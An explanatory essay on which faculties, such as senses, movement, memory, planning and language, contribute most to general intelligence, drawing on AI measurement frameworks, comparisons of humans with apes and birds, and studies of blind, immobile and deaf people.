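# Which capabilities most contribute to general intelligence, and whether their effects can be predicted

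## Capacities, capabilities and general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried for decades to build machines that have it. Many faculties seem to contribute to it, including sight, hearing, hands, language, memory, planning and the ability to notice one's own mistakes. It is less clear which of these add most to what a person, an animal or a machine can do, and even less clear whether anyone can predict what will change when a system gains a new one. The second question has become practical because AI developers keep giving their systems new senses, tools and kinds of memory, and both they and governments want to know what to expect.

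### A definition that names no faculties

Psychologists have proposed many definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed ten similar ones and found recurring elements: an individual interacts with an environment, has a goal, and must learn because the environment is not fully predictable. In their wording, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives signals and acts, so the definition covers dogs and chess programs as well as people. The range of environments matters most. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

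Legg and Hutter also gave the definition a mathematical form. Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so the agent's expected total reward in an environment μ, or V(μ), also lies between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of these results over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate:

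intelligence = Σ w(μ) · V(μ)

The weight w(μ) depends on the environment's complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and simpler environments get more weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the sum as computable only asymptotically, meaning that calculation can approach its value but not reach it exactly, and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That dispute affects any ranking of faculties, because the weights determine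 which tasks count. For example, spatial memory will look central to intelligence if mazes carry most of the weight, but not if conversation does.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left specific faculties out of their definition. An earlier statement by 52 experts had described intelligence as a capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience, among other things. Legg and Hutter agreed that anyone missing one of these would cope with fewer environments, but they treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever they are, which could include some that humans lack. Their definition is a reasonable place to start because it leaves open which faculties matter.

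### Capacity, capability and contribution

A capacity is a faculty that a system has or lacks, such as sight, movement, planning or working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it). A capability is what the system can do with its capacities and resources. For example, removing an appendix is a capability that depends on the surgeon's capacities, such as eyesight and steady hands, and on resources such as instruments, an operating theatre and an anaesthetist. A surgeon who is barred from the hospital loses this capability but none of the capacities.

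*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) makes a similar distinction. It derives intelligence from mental faculties, and uses "optimization power" for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies, its resources and its ability to get more of them. This difference is easy to overlook with AI. A program that gains access to a bank account can do much more than before without gaining a new mental faculty.

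The contribution of a capacity is the amount by which capability changes when someone adds, removes or improves that capacity and leaves the rest as it was. In Legg and Hutter's terms it is the difference between two sums:

contribution = Σ w(μ) · [V(μ) with the capacity − V(μ) without it]

The bracket can be large in one environment and zero in the next. Sight adds a lot to driving and nothing to mental arithmetic.

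The formula is harder to apply to senses and limbs than to memory or planning. Legg and Hutter fix the possible observations and actions before the agent starts, so eyes and hands are part of the channel between agent and environment, while memory and planning are part of the agent. To compare a sighted agent with a blind one, a tester would have to send both the visual signal and let the blind one ignore it.

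### The candidates

Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The paper proposes ten faculties, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, as the key to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg, who had declined to list any faculties in 2007, is a co-author. Eight of the ten are building blocks, and the other two are composites that draw on several faculties. The grouping in the last column is not from the paper.

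| Faculty | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Sensory |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer commands | Mainly physical |
| Attention | Focusing on part of a scene, a thought or a task | Reasoning |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction | Reasoning |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Reasoning |
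| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from premises or evidence | Reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Reasoning |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching between tasks | Reasoning |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in a particular domain | Composite |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Composite |

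Burnell and colleagues want testers to give an AI system tasks for each faculty, keep those tasks out of its training data, and set the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile gives the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. It does not weight the faculties, so it can place a system at the 90th percentile for memory and the 20th for planning without indicating which matters more. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people manage. This is plausible, since a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step work. But they concede that empirical work still has to demonstrate these relationships and establish how important each faculty is for practical tasks. They also find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition,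 attention, learning and social cognition, so these four faculties cannot yet be measured well.

**Senses.** Vision on the DeepMind list ranges from detecting edges, colour and depth to recognising objects and following events in a video. Hearing has a similar range, from simple to complex. Text is listed separately because AI models take it in directly, whereas people see or touch it. This direct input has flaws, as the models' difficulties with spelling show. Burnell and colleagues leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list. They think each would probably help a system, for instance in cooking or manufacturing, but they call the senses' relative importance for intelligent behaviour unclear and doubt that a system needs every sense to behave intelligently.

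Machines can also have senses that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In *What is a codic cortex?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) described a more speculative one, a sense for program code. He named it by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes take in. He argued that human programmers read code line by line and build up an argument about what the whole will do. Unless the program is very small, they lose track and end up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and notice features in it the way people see edges. These would include a missing check for a null pointer (a reference that points to nothing) and, at a higher level, modularity. For the lower layers of this sense, Yudkowsky suggested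 simulating each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

According to Sotala, a sense for code would have to pick out what stays constant behind a changing signal, as human vision does when it recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. It would recognise two programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers, one by calling itself and one by looping, as the same piece of code.

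Yudkowsky added that a sense is useful only inside a larger system that forms concepts from what the sense delivers. He argued that Deep Blue had no sense for chess because it searched through positions without noticing the patterns that recurred among them. If he is right, the value of a new sense depends heavily on the rest of the system. He argued by analogy, though, and reported no experiment. Burnell and colleagues treat understanding code more modestly, as one part of reading text.

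**Movement, dexterity and control of machines.** The DeepMind list has three kinds of action: moving a body or a robot, operating a computer through key presses and mouse movements, and using tools, which can be any outside object, system or resource that serves a goal. This category covers only execution, so a robot that had excellent control of its hands but couldn't work out what to do with them would score well on generation and badly on planning. The list has thirteen abilities for vision but only one line for bodily movement and no separate entry for dexterity, so the framework is little help in comparing the importance of physical skill and vision.

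Tool use also makes it harder to distinguish a capacity from a resource. Most AI models now work inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events also becomes a test of web search once the system can go online. They argue that the people who provide the human baseline should at least have the same tools.

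**Memory, planning, learning and self-monitoring.** The list's memory category covers facts, events, skills and things one means to do later. Working memory is grouped with planning under executive functions because it involves manipulating information as well as keeping it. Learning and memory are hard to separate in a test, but they can fail separately. A system might recall its old facts perfectly but be unable to take in a correction, which is a learning problem, or take in the correction and later lose it, which is a memory problem. Many current AI systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, and Burnell and colleagues think that robust behaviour will require a system to keep learning and retain what it learns. Self-monitoring, which they call metacognition, includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and changing strategy in response.

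These capacities depend on one another. For example, planning uses memory, and self-monitoring improves learning. This makes it hard to measure how much one capacity contributes, because that requires changing it while the others stay constant.

### Advantages that only digital minds have

In 2012, Sotala surveyed differences between machines and people that do not appear on any list of human faculties, considering both AI systems and hypothetical computer copies of human brains.

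Speed is the simplest capability. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking in a year. But adding processors does not always make a mind much faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If 90% of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times faster. Sotala suggests that the surplus processors could serve as something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once.

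Digital minds might also rewrite their own algorithms or design new mental modules, including new senses. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, roughly 1,000-fold from hardware and 43,000-fold from better algorithms. A human needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, whereas a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Copies could share a single goal and so cooperate without the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups, and once one copy had mastered a skill, it could pass it on to the rest.

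Copying already happens, since AI companies routinely run one model on many machines at once. The other advantages are less certain. Sotala left open how far digital minds could realise them, and most depend on minds being easy to modify. Skills, for example, can be transferred between minds only to the extent that they form self-contained modules.

Speed and copying are also not capacities in the sense used above. They let a system do more of what it can already do, but running a thousand copies of a program that cannot see does not enable it to see. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although they want testers to measure it for each faculty.

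### Ways to measure a contribution

Researchers can compare systems that already differ in a capacity, such as two species or a deaf person and a hearing one. But such systems usually differ in other ways too, and the test may favour one of them. Rats, as Legg and Hutter mention, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a visual test could make them look slow. A cleaner method is ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures what is lost. Engineers can also add a component and measure what is gained. Statisticians can measure a capacity and success across many systems and see how closely the two vary together. The same kind of data is used to derive the general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in people's test scores.

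These methods can rank the same capacities differently. For example, a hypothetical household robot might complete 10 of 100 chores without sight, touch or planning, and 85 with all three.

| Capacity | Chores done with this capacity alone | Chores done with the other two but without this one |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 40 | 70 |
| Touch | 30 | 80 |
| Planning | 10 | 45 |

Adding sight alone to the bare robot lets it do 30 more chores, and adding touch alone lets it do 20 more. Adding planning alone makes no difference, because a robot without senses has no information to plan with. The ranking changes when one capacity is removed from the complete robot. It can do 40 fewer chores without planning, 15 fewer without sight and 5 fewer without touch. Sight and touch partly make up for each other's loss because, for example, the robot can find a dropped spoon with either one.

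Suppose a statistician studies a fleet in which every robot sees and plans equally well but only some have touch. Touch correlates with success, since robots with it complete 85 chores and those without it complete 80. Sight and planning correlate with nothing because they do not vary. A shopper who compares a robot that sees and plans (80 chores) with one that has only touch (30) learns that the first completes 50 more chores, but not how much sight and planning each contributed to the difference.

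All four engineers measured correctly, but they started with different robots. If the first engineer had started with a robot that could already see, adding planning would have enabled 40 more chores instead of none.

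## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Humans are more numerous and widespread than most other vertebrates, and no other animal has comparable technology. Other animals have many of the faculties on psychologists' lists, so one way to find out which faculties matter is to look for what only humans have. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed decades of such comparisons and concluded that no single trait accounts for the difference. Scrub jays, for example, remember what food they hid, where and when. In one experiment they stored extra food in a room where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Apes will pass up a small reward now for a tool that gets them a better one later. Laland and Seed think humans stand out as all-rounders, since some species rival them in a speciality but none consistently beats them across many kinds of task.

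This does not show where humans' all-round ability comes from. Humans may be cleverer as individuals, or they may learn from one another so well that each generation starts with what the previous one knew.

### The same tests for children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They reasoned that if humans have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of test. If humans have a special gift for learning from others, there should be an age, before school and writing have improved their other skills, when children lead only on social tests.

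The participants were 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries (average age 10) and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia (average age 6). Each participant did 16 tasks over several days, which took three to five hours in total. In many of the tasks, an experimenter hid a reward and the participant pointed to where it was. The table gives the share of correct responses for each domain and some of its tasks.

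| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward that moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Locating a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
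| Understanding a cue to where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as chimpanzees or orangutans on social tasks. They took this as strong support for the idea that humans have a special ability for social learning.

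The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each participant attempted once and either passed or failed. The chimpanzees' large lead on it offsets the children's lead on the three other tests of cause and effect. Without it, the children average about 73% on the remaining nine physical tasks and the chimpanzees 68%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Still, the children's 5-point lead on these physical tasks is much smaller than their 38-point lead on social tasks.

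The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies using the same social tasks, apes showed no sign of doing better with a partner of their own species. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate temperament test. This fairly answers the concern that the apes were nervous, but not the concern that language helped the children, who had been talking for about a year and had spent that year learning from people.

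Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed much like apes. Either baboons, ravens and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences between them, in which case the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems.

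Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, explain the children's social lead without assuming a special social ability. In their view, humans can store more information than other primates and pass it more quickly between memory, attention and learning. Copying is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with another person's pace. They cite a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only children of three and four managed the third. They also point out that humans are better at remembering objects and at simple learning, which a purely social ability would not explain. A direct test would compare how fast each species learns with and without a demonstrator, but Cantlon and Piantadosi say researchers rarely make this comparison.

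### Brain size and neuron counts

If humans and apes differ in general capacity, some physical measure of the brain should predict how well a species does on many kinds of test. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled earlier studies of nonhuman primates and found that some species consistently outperformed others across a broad range of tasks. In 2007 the same team compared eight measures of brain size as predictors of this general ability. According to Grand Valley State University, the success of overall brain size and overall neocortex size surprised them. (The neocortex is the outer layer of a mammal's brain.)

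People have long judged brains by their size relative to the body. A simple ratio doesn't work, because marmosets' brains make up about 2.7% of their body weight and human brains only 2%, as BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) points out. The encephalisation quotient, or EQ, divides a species' actual brain size by the size expected for an animal of its weight. *A farewell to EQ* argues that this corrects too much for weight. Using the difference between males and females of the same species, it estimates that expected brain size grows with body weight to the power of only about 0.27. An animal twice as heavy would then need a brain about 21% larger to be equally intelligent.

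Absolute brain size also has problems as a predictor of intelligence. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and men have larger brains than women on average, though their IQs don't differ consistently. Deaner raised both points himself in *Bigger is smarter* (2007) and thought some correction for body size was probably necessary.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 primates and other animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it had to reach around to the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted success best. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but the size of their social groups did not predict success.

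It is unclear what these tasks measure. MacLean's team described it as self-control, but *The comparative science of "self-control"* denies that the results reveal how self-control evolved. Laland and Seed add that scores on the two tasks do not correlate, which makes it harder to argue that both measure the same ability. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that MacLean's own analysis found the link with brain size in monkeys and apes but not in the other mammals.

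Birds also complicate the link between brain size and self-control. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi and colleagues found that these birds do as well as great apes at holding back a tempting movement. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicted performance among the birds, although their brains are all far smaller than those of the primates they equalled. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports another exception, a small songbird.

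A possible explanation, from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, is that brains of the same size can hold very different numbers of neurons. She dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. By her counts, the human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, while the much heavier elephant cortex has fewer than 6 billion. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. She also found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly note that crows and their relatives have neurons packed about as densely as those of primates.

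Neuron counts account for the abilities of elephants and crows better than brain volume does, though estimates of the counts for whales and dolphins still conflict. Neuron counts also make it plausible that human abilities came from more of the same brain tissue rather than from a new organ. But they don't explain why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, and nobody knows how to predict agriculture or spaceflight from that difference.

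### Hands, tools and bodies

A large brain may be of little use to an animal that cannot handle things. Dolphins can learn a vocabulary of signs and follow instructions made up of a noun and a verb, but they have flippers and live in water, where they cannot make fire, so they could not have made pottery or metal however intelligent they were. Elephants have even larger brains, and their trunks can grasp and pull, so their bodies are a weaker explanation for their failure to develop technology. Their low number of cortical neurons may be a better one.

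Octopuses are dexterous, with eight flexible, suckered arms, but they have almost no chance to pass on what they learn about their surroundings. Most species live for only a year or two, largely alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch.

New Caledonian crows have no hands, but they are among the few birds that use tools flexibly. In one experiment, a crow bent a piece of wire into a hook. According to Laland and Seed, children who have to make such a tool on their own do no better than tool-using animals until they are eight or nine. Chimpanzees have about 20 types of tool and sometimes use as many as five to reach one goal, but they have trouble when a tool works because of something they can't see, such as gravity or support. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that animals rarely use one tool to make another or combine several objects in a sequence of steps, both of which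 humans do all the time.

Judging from these cases, neither a large brain nor dexterity seems to be enough. Better hands probably account for little of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees can already grip, poke, strip and hammer, yet have only a small set of tools. But Laland and Seed note that flexible tool users tend to be dexterous, eat a varied diet and handle objects a lot, so hands may still have affected which mental abilities were worth having. No animal without hands has a brain like ours, so we cannot make the comparison that would settle the matter.

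### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute human dominance to the general intelligence of individuals. They make this argument in *Humanity's Special Power*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of advanced AI. On this view, bees inherit the ability to build hives and beavers the ability to build dams, while people inherit neither but can learn both, along with shipbuilding and calculus. Evolution cannot have prepared humans for each of these skills separately. A ship's captain and a smith both have to combine small actions into long plans and correct their movements as they go, though their work seems unrelated. A brain that is better at such things will be better at many trades.

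The best evidence for this position comes from apes that grew up among people. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned the meaning of more than 300 signs of American Sign Language. The longest recorded utterance of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, had sixteen signs, but only five were different and most of it was a repeated request for an orange. Two-year-old children already produce complex sentences on many subjects. According to Laland and Seed, apes reared by humans do better on tests than other apes but remain clearly behind humans. If culture alone explained most of the gap between humans and other apes, these apes should have gained much more from living among people.

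The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the Herrmann study, give much more weight to culture. Henrich describes a feedback loop in which useful knowledge gives an advantage to people with bigger brains who are better at learning from others, and these people then accumulate more knowledge. His evidence includes explorers who got lost and died in places where local people lived comfortably. Isaac Strain's expedition to the Darien forest of Panama in the 1850s, for instance, set out with ample supplies and cooperated well, but the men failed to make fishhooks or canoes or work out which fruits were safe. The Cuna people, whose brains were no different from the explorers', had lived in the region for centuries.

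Experiments on copying support the same conclusion. If a demonstrator taps a box for no reason before raking out a reward, children tap it too, while chimpanzees tend to skip the useless step. Copying every step is sensible in a society that depends on technology whose workings are hard to see, even if it looks foolish in a laboratory. Adults, too, often understand simple tools poorly and make up false explanations of how they work. Copying therefore lets a group keep and improve a technique that no member could have invented alone or can fully explain.

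History also offers some evidence for the importance of culture. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and differences in the brain are unlikely to explain why people today are so much more powerful than their foraging ancestors. Laland and Seed think humans would have seemed less distinctive 50,000 years ago.

Those who credit individual intelligence can reply that someone had to discover each part of the Cuna's knowledge, and that the monkeys in the same forest never built a canoe. Those who credit culture can reply that discovery needs less insight than this suggests, because many people make small changes and others copy the ones that work. Herrmann's toddlers also scored 86% on learning from a demonstration, compared with 10% for chimpanzees. An ape in a human household may fail to benefit from human culture because it lacks this skill, not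 because it is less intelligent in general. Herrmann and colleagues predicted that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Cases of language deprivation provide some evidence about this prediction.

Culture is the better explanation of why modern societies can do so much more than early ones, but it cannot fully explain why humans differ from chimpanzees, because the apes raised in a human culture absorbed so little of it. Some inherited difference in the brain must account for that. The two sides disagree about whether this difference improved thinking in general or mainly the ability to learn from others. Cantlon and Piantadosi make the best case for a general improvement, because the human advantage also appears in tasks with no social content. But they have not yet shown that a larger capacity produces the particular skills in which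 toddlers are so far ahead.

Learning from others and learning alone may not be separable abilities. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more opportunity to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, more cautious and better at holding back impulses. Forss and colleagues think that evolution, by favouring animals that learned well from others, also made them better at learning alone. This fits the cultural explanation, but it means that a long cultural history can produce an animal with more general intelligence.

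### One case with many possible causes

Human dominance arose only once, and researchers cannot rerun evolution with smaller brains, clumsier hands or no language to see how the species would fare. They also cannot isolate the contribution of any one capacity, because many traits changed together during human evolution. Laland and Seed describe how this may have happened. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they benefit only animals that can get rich food. Getting it took skill, tools and cooperation, which people learned from one another over many years, and a longer life gave them more time to use what they had learned. Better food could then support an even larger brain, so each factor would be both a cause and an effect of the others.

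Comparing many living species helps only a little in identifying which capabilities contribute most to general intelligence. Shultz and Dunbar combined 44 published analyses of primate brain evolution and found that cognition, social life and cooperation correlated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet and the pace of life correlated with brain size relative to the body. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether social life or food appears to matter more. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) notes that recent studies contradict one another on this question.

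The most informative species to compare with modern humans are extinct. Neanderthals had large brains, capable hands and stone tools, and some researchers think sophisticated language goes back at least 500,000 years, to the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans. Yet Neanderthals died out while modern humans spread across the world. Comparisons with chimpanzees, crows and dolphins are unlikely to reveal what made the difference between these two species.

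## People who lack a sense, movement, language or part of the brain

Researchers can isolate the effect of a capacity better by studying people who lack it than by comparing species. A blind woman and her sighted neighbour belong to the same species and usually share a culture, so they differ in fewer other ways. But whatever caused the loss may also have done other damage, and people spend years adapting, so their other strengths partly make up for the missing one. These cases therefore show the effect of lacking a capacity after a lifetime of compensation, which may be much smaller than the effect immediately after losing it.

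### Sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would make a blind person understand light and colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, examined what blind people know about how animals look. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

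| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between blind and sighted participants was not statistically significant for shape but was large for colour, even though colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than memorising descriptions. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63% chose the giraffe, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. This method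 sometimes works better than looking. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants but only 20% of sighted ones correctly answered that sharks have scales.

*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) disputed part of this. If sighted people's ordinary talk is a poor guide to the colours of animals, blind people might not know those colours but could still learn a lot from descriptions of other things. Either way, not knowing that flamingos are pink is different from not understanding colour. In a later experiment by Bedny's team, participants heard about invented objects, such as a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb, and judged how likely another one was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers (The Brighter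 Side of News, *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*). Animals may also be an unusually hard subject. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share most of what they know about objects and animals, with the greatest differences in detail for animals.

Sight might matter more for understanding people, because babies watch faces and follow other people's gaze long before they can talk. Psychologists often measure this understanding with a false-belief test, which checks whether a child realises that someone else can be mistaken. In a version that needs no pictures, the child hears a familiar song end in an unexpected way, then says what a friend who has not heard it would expect. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) cites a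 study that gave such tests to 45 blind and 37 sighted children. The sighted children passed reliably at 5.1 years and the blind children at 6.7.

Richardson and colleagues then read 20 short stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged 4 to 11 and asked what the characters thought and why they acted as they did. The blind children answered 70% of the questions correctly and the sighted children 80%. Including one more sighted child, who was just under four, makes this difference statistically insignificant. Results from other groups conflict. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that 23 totally blind children aged 7 to 10 scored lower on false-belief tests than 60 sighted children, and that the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*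 reports no deficit when the tests are verbal and suit blind children. The cause of blindness may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, recent studies find delays mainly in children whose blindness has neural causes, not in those whose blindness comes from the eye alone.

People born blind catch up with sighted people in understanding other minds by adulthood. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of adults who had been blind from birth while they listened to stories, and found that the same regions responded to other people's beliefs as in sighted adults, even when those beliefs came from seeing something. Sight probably helps children understand other minds sooner, but they can develop that understanding without it.

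### Movement

If children learn to think partly by exploring and handling things, those who have hardly ever moved should do badly on intelligence tests. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, lets researchers test this. Children with type 1 never sit unaided, those with type 2 sit but never walk unaided, and those with type 3 learn to walk but may later need a wheelchair.

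The largest study, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (von Gontard et al., 2002), compared 96 patients aged 6 to 18 with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, and their scores did not differ between the three types of the disease. The adolescent patients scored higher than the healthy controls, and the researchers thought they had probably developed mental skills to compensate for their physical disability. But of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with type 1, the most severe. Only 18 of the children tested had type 1, and some were borderline cases, so the study is good evidence about children who cannot walk but much weaker evidence about children who can barely move.

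Two small studies of younger children, summarised in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, suggest that the distinction matters. Twelve children with type 2, aged between one and a half and three, did as well as 12 healthy children on a spatial search task. Twelve with type 1, aged three to four and a half, were worse than 12 healthy children at matching pairs. But the children with type 1 also had trouble speaking, so the second study cannot show that limited movement caused the difference.

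*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a 2026 review, also finds normal overall IQ in types 2 and 3, but lower scores for working memory and processing speed, especially in type 2. Tests of processing speed are timed and usually require the child to mark or point at something, so weak hands could lower the score directly. The working-memory scores are harder to explain by weak hands, because many of those tests are spoken. Growing up without much movement may impair working memory, or the disease may affect the brain as well as the muscles.

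### Language

Between 90% and 96% of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom know no sign language, and many of these children go for years without any language they can fully perceive. Deaf children who sign from early childhood have the same hearing loss without the delay in language, so comparing the two groups can separate the effect of missing language from the effect of not hearing. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, cite several studies in which late signers were delayed in understanding false beliefs but early signers were not. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time* points out that late signers are delayed even on tests that need very little language, so their difficulty is not just in following the instructions.

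A more extreme comparison comes from Nicaragua, which had no established sign language until schools for deaf children opened there in the late 1970s and early 1980s and the pupils began to create one. Some deaf Nicaraguans started signing as small children, some as adults, and some never did. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 signers, none of whom had a deficit in non-verbal intelligence. In one of their false-belief problems, a man has caught an old boot but thinks it is a fish, and the participant has to choose the picture that belongs in his thought bubble. Ten of the 11 people who had started signing by age 10 passed, compared with 4 of the 11 who had started between ages 12 and 33. The number of years they had been signing did not predict whether they passed.

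The late learners still recognized mental states in other people. When they retold a silent cartoon about a man tempted to keep some lost money, they mentioned on average 5.6 of the eight mental states that fluent signers mention. The early learners mentioned 6.6, but the difference was not significant. The late learners who had failed the false-belief test mostly left out deception and ignorance, the states in which someone's beliefs differ from the facts. Age ten is not a strict cut-off, since one person who first encountered sign language at 29 passed the test and mentioned all eight states.

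Early and late signers differ in more than language, because the late ones had also missed years of school and ordinary conversation with other children. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) dealt with some of these differences by following the same Nicaraguan signers for two years. According to Scientific American, the signers saw pictures in which a boy hides a toy under a bed and leaves, and another boy then moves it. They had to choose whether the first boy would look in the old place or the new one. Signers whose language grew during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. The Transmitter cautions that nobody had used eye tracking to see whether the adults who failed would still look in the right place, as toddlers do before they can give the right answer.

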